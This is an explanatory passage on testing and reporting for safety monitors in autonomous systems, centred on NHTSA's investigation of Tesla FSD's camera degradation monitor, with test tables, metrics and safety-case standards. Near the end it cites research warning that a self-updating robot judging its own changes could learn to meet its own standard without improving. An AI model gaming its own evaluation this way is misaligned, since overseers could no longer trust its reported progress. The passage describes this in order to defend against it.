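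FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to recognise when the cameras are performing worse and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

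The description fits a shared cause, although NHTSA does not call it one. Glare can hide a vehicle from the driving model and also degrade the images the monitor uses to recognise the problem. A shared camera does not make such a failure inevitable, because a washed-out image can be easy to recognise. On the runway images, a simple check of brightness and contrast caught nearly all errors in heavy fog. The monitor's threshold or training data may therefore also be at fault, but the public documents do not show whether either is.

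The fallback in these cars is the driver, who may also depend on the monitor. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver's eyes are a separate sensor, but fog and glare affect them too.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim.

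The nine crashes are not enough to calculate the monitor's miss rate. NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars, but the calculation would also require knowing how often those cars encountered such conditions and how often the monitor worked. NHTSA believes its count may omit some crashes, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

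In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or pushes for a recall. It is also examining six more recent incidents. In July, it sent Tesla the letter, which contained 24 requests. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla received an extension until 23 September for eight of them. The investigation still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no sign of a recall. Some of the evidence may not become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists.

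### When someone falsifies the measurements

Readings can also be wrong because someone falsified them. Wang and colleagues distinguish such manipulation from errors that arise without an attacker, because explaining a failure requires knowing which occurred.

Most statistical checks assume random error. The false-alarm rate of a cumulative sum and the guarantee of a conformal threshold both apply to readings that nobody has manipulated. An attacker who controls the readings can choose values that don't follow those statistics, so a detection rate measured on random faults is a poor predictor of how often the checks will catch deliberate ones. Adding more checks on the same data helps only a little, because the attacker can falsify that data.

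The main defence is a trusted sensor that measures the same quantity independently, over a connection that the attacker cannot alter. It need not be very precise. Suppose a trusted radar is accurate to within 1 metre, and the program raises an alarm only if the radar and camera differ by more than 2 metres. A false camera distance can then be off by at most 3 metres without raising an alarm. If the filter adds 3 metres to its margin, an error of this size cannot make it brake too late.

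When the two sensors disagree by more than the tolerance, the program should rely on the trusted sensor and switch to a fallback that needs only that sensor. It should not average the two readings, because the average would still include the false value.

### A test procedure

The final tests have to run the complete system in a closed loop, so that each command affects the next observation. Recorded drives are good enough for testing many monitors but not a filter, because when the filter brakes, the recording continues as if the car had not slowed down.

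The test must not share the system's errors. If the simulator and the filter both assume that the car can brake at 8 m/s², every simulated stop will succeed, even if the real brakes are weaker. Wang and colleagues argue that a learned simulator's results count as evidence only if the simulator is independent enough of the system it evaluates. Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which the testers are independent too. They check the model before deployment and include samples that probe the limits of its performance.

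Engineers should finalize the model, the thresholds, the filter's settings and the required results before the first test run. The tests should cover at least the following conditions.

| Test | Example for the car | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Dry road, clear view, obstacles at various distances | The car completes the trip with few unnecessary interventions |
| At the edge of the ODD | Visibility reduced in steps to the stated minimum | The car slows down enough to stop within its view |
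| Beyond the ODD | Visibility below the minimum | The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over in time |
| Sensor faults | Speed 10% low, frozen image, missing radar | An alarm while a safe response is still possible |
| Changed dynamics | Half the usual braking, a heavy load | A safe stop, or an alarm early enough for one |
| Delays | Images 0.2 seconds old, brakes slow to respond | The program rejects old data and allows for the slow brakes |
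| Infeasible constraints | An obstacle appears 15 metres ahead at 20 metres per second | The filter finds no permitted command and brakes fully |
| Recovery | The fog lifts or the sensor works again | Control returns once, without switching back and forth |

Testing in steps at the edge of the ODD shows where the system begins to fail. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay before braking and a braking distance of 25 metres, needs 35 metres to stop. If it does not slow down as visibility drops, it should avoid a collision at 40 metres of visibility but not at 30. If it already collides at 60 metres, it has a problem that the calculation did not include.

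In tests outside the operational design domain (ODD), the monitor must raise an alarm even if the car drives well. If the car drives through fog that the ODD excludes and the monitor raises no alarm, the monitor has failed the test, even if there was no collision.

The test with infeasible constraints checks whether the system still does something useful when harm is unavoidable. The car needs 25 metres to stop and has 15, but full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 to less than 13 metres per second. The worst result would be for the filter to find no solution and pass on the policy's original command.

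Testers should inject a fault at its source, before the signal splits, so that it reaches both the policy and the monitor as a real fault would. If they corrupt only the policy's copy of an image, the monitor may raise an alarm that it would not raise with a real camera fault.

Faults can also combine, for instance when a car with weak brakes drives into fog. Eight conditions with three levels each give 6,561 combinations, which is too many for a test track. But they contain only 252 pairs of settings from different conditions, and about 15 well-chosen runs can cover every pair at least once. One run per pair can show which pairs need more testing, but it does not measure a failure rate.

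In simulation, engineers should also repeat the tests with one safeguard switched off at a time. If the results stay the same without the monitor, either the monitor contributed nothing or another component covered the same hazards. Engineers should be able to tell which from the logs.

### What to report

A single safety score can hide a serious weakness, so a test report should include at least six measures, with separate figures for each condition.

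| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Hazards that each check missed, and those that all of them missed |
| False alarms | Alarms without a hazard, per hour and per trip |
| Interventions | Corrections by the filter and switches to the fallback, divided into necessary and unnecessary ones |
| Delay | Time from when a hazard becomes detectable to the alarm, and from the alarm to the response |
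| Task success | Trips completed without breaking a limit |
| Successful recoveries | Interventions after which the machine reached a safe state, and those after which it resumed its task |

The runway study measures safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. These metrics cover missed hazards and part of the loss caused by false alarms, but not delay or recovery.

The letter to Tesla shows how much detail a regulator may want. NHTSA requests the monitor's counts of correct and incorrect detections, its thresholds, and the date of and reason for every adjustment. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test data contain, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. It also divides the delay into three stages: from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage, and from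 an alert to the disengagement. With these figures, an engineer could tell whether a late warning came from slow detection or from a slow decision.

Averages are a poor way to report delays. Suppose 95% of alerts come six seconds before a driver has to act and 5% come half a second before. The average is 5.7 seconds, but one driver in 20 has too little time to respond. The report should therefore include the share of alerts that came too late.

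### Why fewer interventions can be a bad sign

The number of interventions can fall because the policy makes fewer mistakes or because someone has loosened a threshold, but developers often treat the fall as a sign of progress. The following invented figures are for 1,000 test scenarios.

| Version | Dangerous proposals | Stopped | Missed | Unnecessary interventions | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
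| Original | 100 | 95 | 5 | 30 | 125 |
| Better policy | 40 | 38 | 2 | 30 | 68 |
| Looser threshold | 100 | 65 | 35 | 3 | 68 |

The better policy and the looser threshold both reduce interventions from 125 to 68. The better policy also reduces missed hazards from five to two, while the looser threshold increases them to 35. Easier conditions, such as a summer without fog, can also reduce interventions, as can a filter that has stopped working. Fewer interventions may save money, but as Gao and colleagues note, a robot that does not get the help it needs can become less safe or fail its task. In the power-grid study, the two-level policy needed far fewer vetoes after an outage, and this was an improvement because the grid also survived longer.

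Engineers can separate the explanations by running the old and new policies under both the old and new thresholds, on the same scenarios. If the new policy needs fewer interventions than the old one when both use the old threshold, the policy has improved. If the old policy also needs fewer interventions under the new threshold than under the old one, at least part of the reduction comes from the threshold.

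The hazards in this test must be labeled independently of the monitor. If the labels came from the monitor, loosening its threshold would reduce the number of recorded hazards, and none would count as missed. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to robots that update themselves. A component that approves changes must not judge changes to itself, because it could learn to meet its own standard without getting better. They propose an outside evaluator with tasks and scoring rules that the robot can neither read nor train on. When new tasks are added to the test, old versions must be retested, or the comparison must use a subset of tasks that never changes.

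In its questions about Tesla's monitor, NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether each led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This change could affect how drivers respond even if the monitor's detection rate stayed the same.

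### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, developers start with the safety requirements for the whole system and work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard. From this they derive requirements for each component and collect evidence that it meets them in the stated environment. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the developers must keep it up to date for as long as the system operates.

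The main claim for the car could be that it does not hit stationary obstacles within its ODD. Supporting claims would cover the monitor's detection rate, the filter's braking model and the time the fallback needs. If the argument multiplies two miss rates of 5% to get 0.25%, it also needs a claim, backed by evidence, that the misses are independent. Engineers could support the joint figure directly by testing both checks on about 1,200 representative hazards. If no hazard gets past both, the joint miss rate is below 0.25% with 95% confidence.

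The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 provides guidance on the architecture for aircraft. It describes a structure close to the Simplex design, so the same questions about shared sensors apply.

The European aviation regulator EASA concentrates on the learned component. The second issue of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the operational domain, justify their data and training process, and monitor during operation whether inputs stay within the boundaries for which the developers have shown acceptable performance. The guidance is not binding by itself. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

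For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has a similar role. It supplements the older standards for faulty electronics and for systems that are unsafe without any fault, and covers safety requirements for AI components, their data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. UL 4600, in its third edition from March 2023, covers the safety case for a complete vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many topics the case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests, so a manufacturer that follows it still has to justify how much risk is acceptable.

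All four documents can change, and UL 4600 went through three editions between 2020 and 2023. A safety case should name the edition it follows, and developers should ask the publisher whether a newer one applies.

Results from operation can also overturn a safety case. Suppose the case is based on one hazard per 1,000 hours of driving and a joint miss rate of 0.25%, which means one missed hazard per 400,000 hours. One miss in the fleet's first 100,000 hours could be bad luck, because the chance of at least one is 22% even if those figures are correct. The chance of three or more is only 0.2%, so after a third miss in that period the developers should withdraw the claim and restrict the cars' operation until they have found the cause.
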